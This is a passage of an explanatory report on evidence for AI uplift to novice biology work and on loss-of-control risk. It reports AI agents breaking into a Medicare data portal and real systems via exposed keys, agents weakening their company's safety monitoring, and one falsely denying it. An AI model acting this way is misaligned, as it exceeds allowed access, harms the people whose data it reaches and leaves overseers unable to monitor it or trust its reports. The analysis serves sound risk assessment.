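The best direct test so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

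This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect a modest effect. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

The result also shows how misleading written tests can be, because giving good advice on paper is evidently much easier than getting a beginner to carry it out. In October 2025, Bengio cited a study in which a model did better than 94% of the experts tested at solving written problems with virology procedures.

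Developers have nevertheless raised their risk ratings. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, which covers weapons of known types. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump. A higher rating can reflect a developer's caution as much as a demonstrated danger.

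The question is unsettled. The trial supports the earlier caution for models that are now more than a year old, but it cannot show what a novice could do with current ones.

### Loss of control

The 2025 Report called loss of control hypothetical. It found only modest progress towards the abilities that losing control would probably require, such as using computers autonomously, breaking into systems and finding ways around human oversight. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still thought that current systems could not pose this risk.

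By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but said the incident was "completely unacceptable".

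On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases that are closer to what the writers had in mind. The agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

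Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Careless containment may therefore explain some of the incidents just as well as the models' skill does.

The nineteen cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which to publish and there is no matching count of the times its agents behaved well. But they show that the January 2025 description of progress as "modest" is out of date, since agents now break into systems and sometimes interfere with oversight outside the laboratory.

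None of the incidents described here is known to have met the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear way to regain it. The likelihood of such a loss is as disputed as before, but the experts who called it implausible within a few years now have more evidence to account for.
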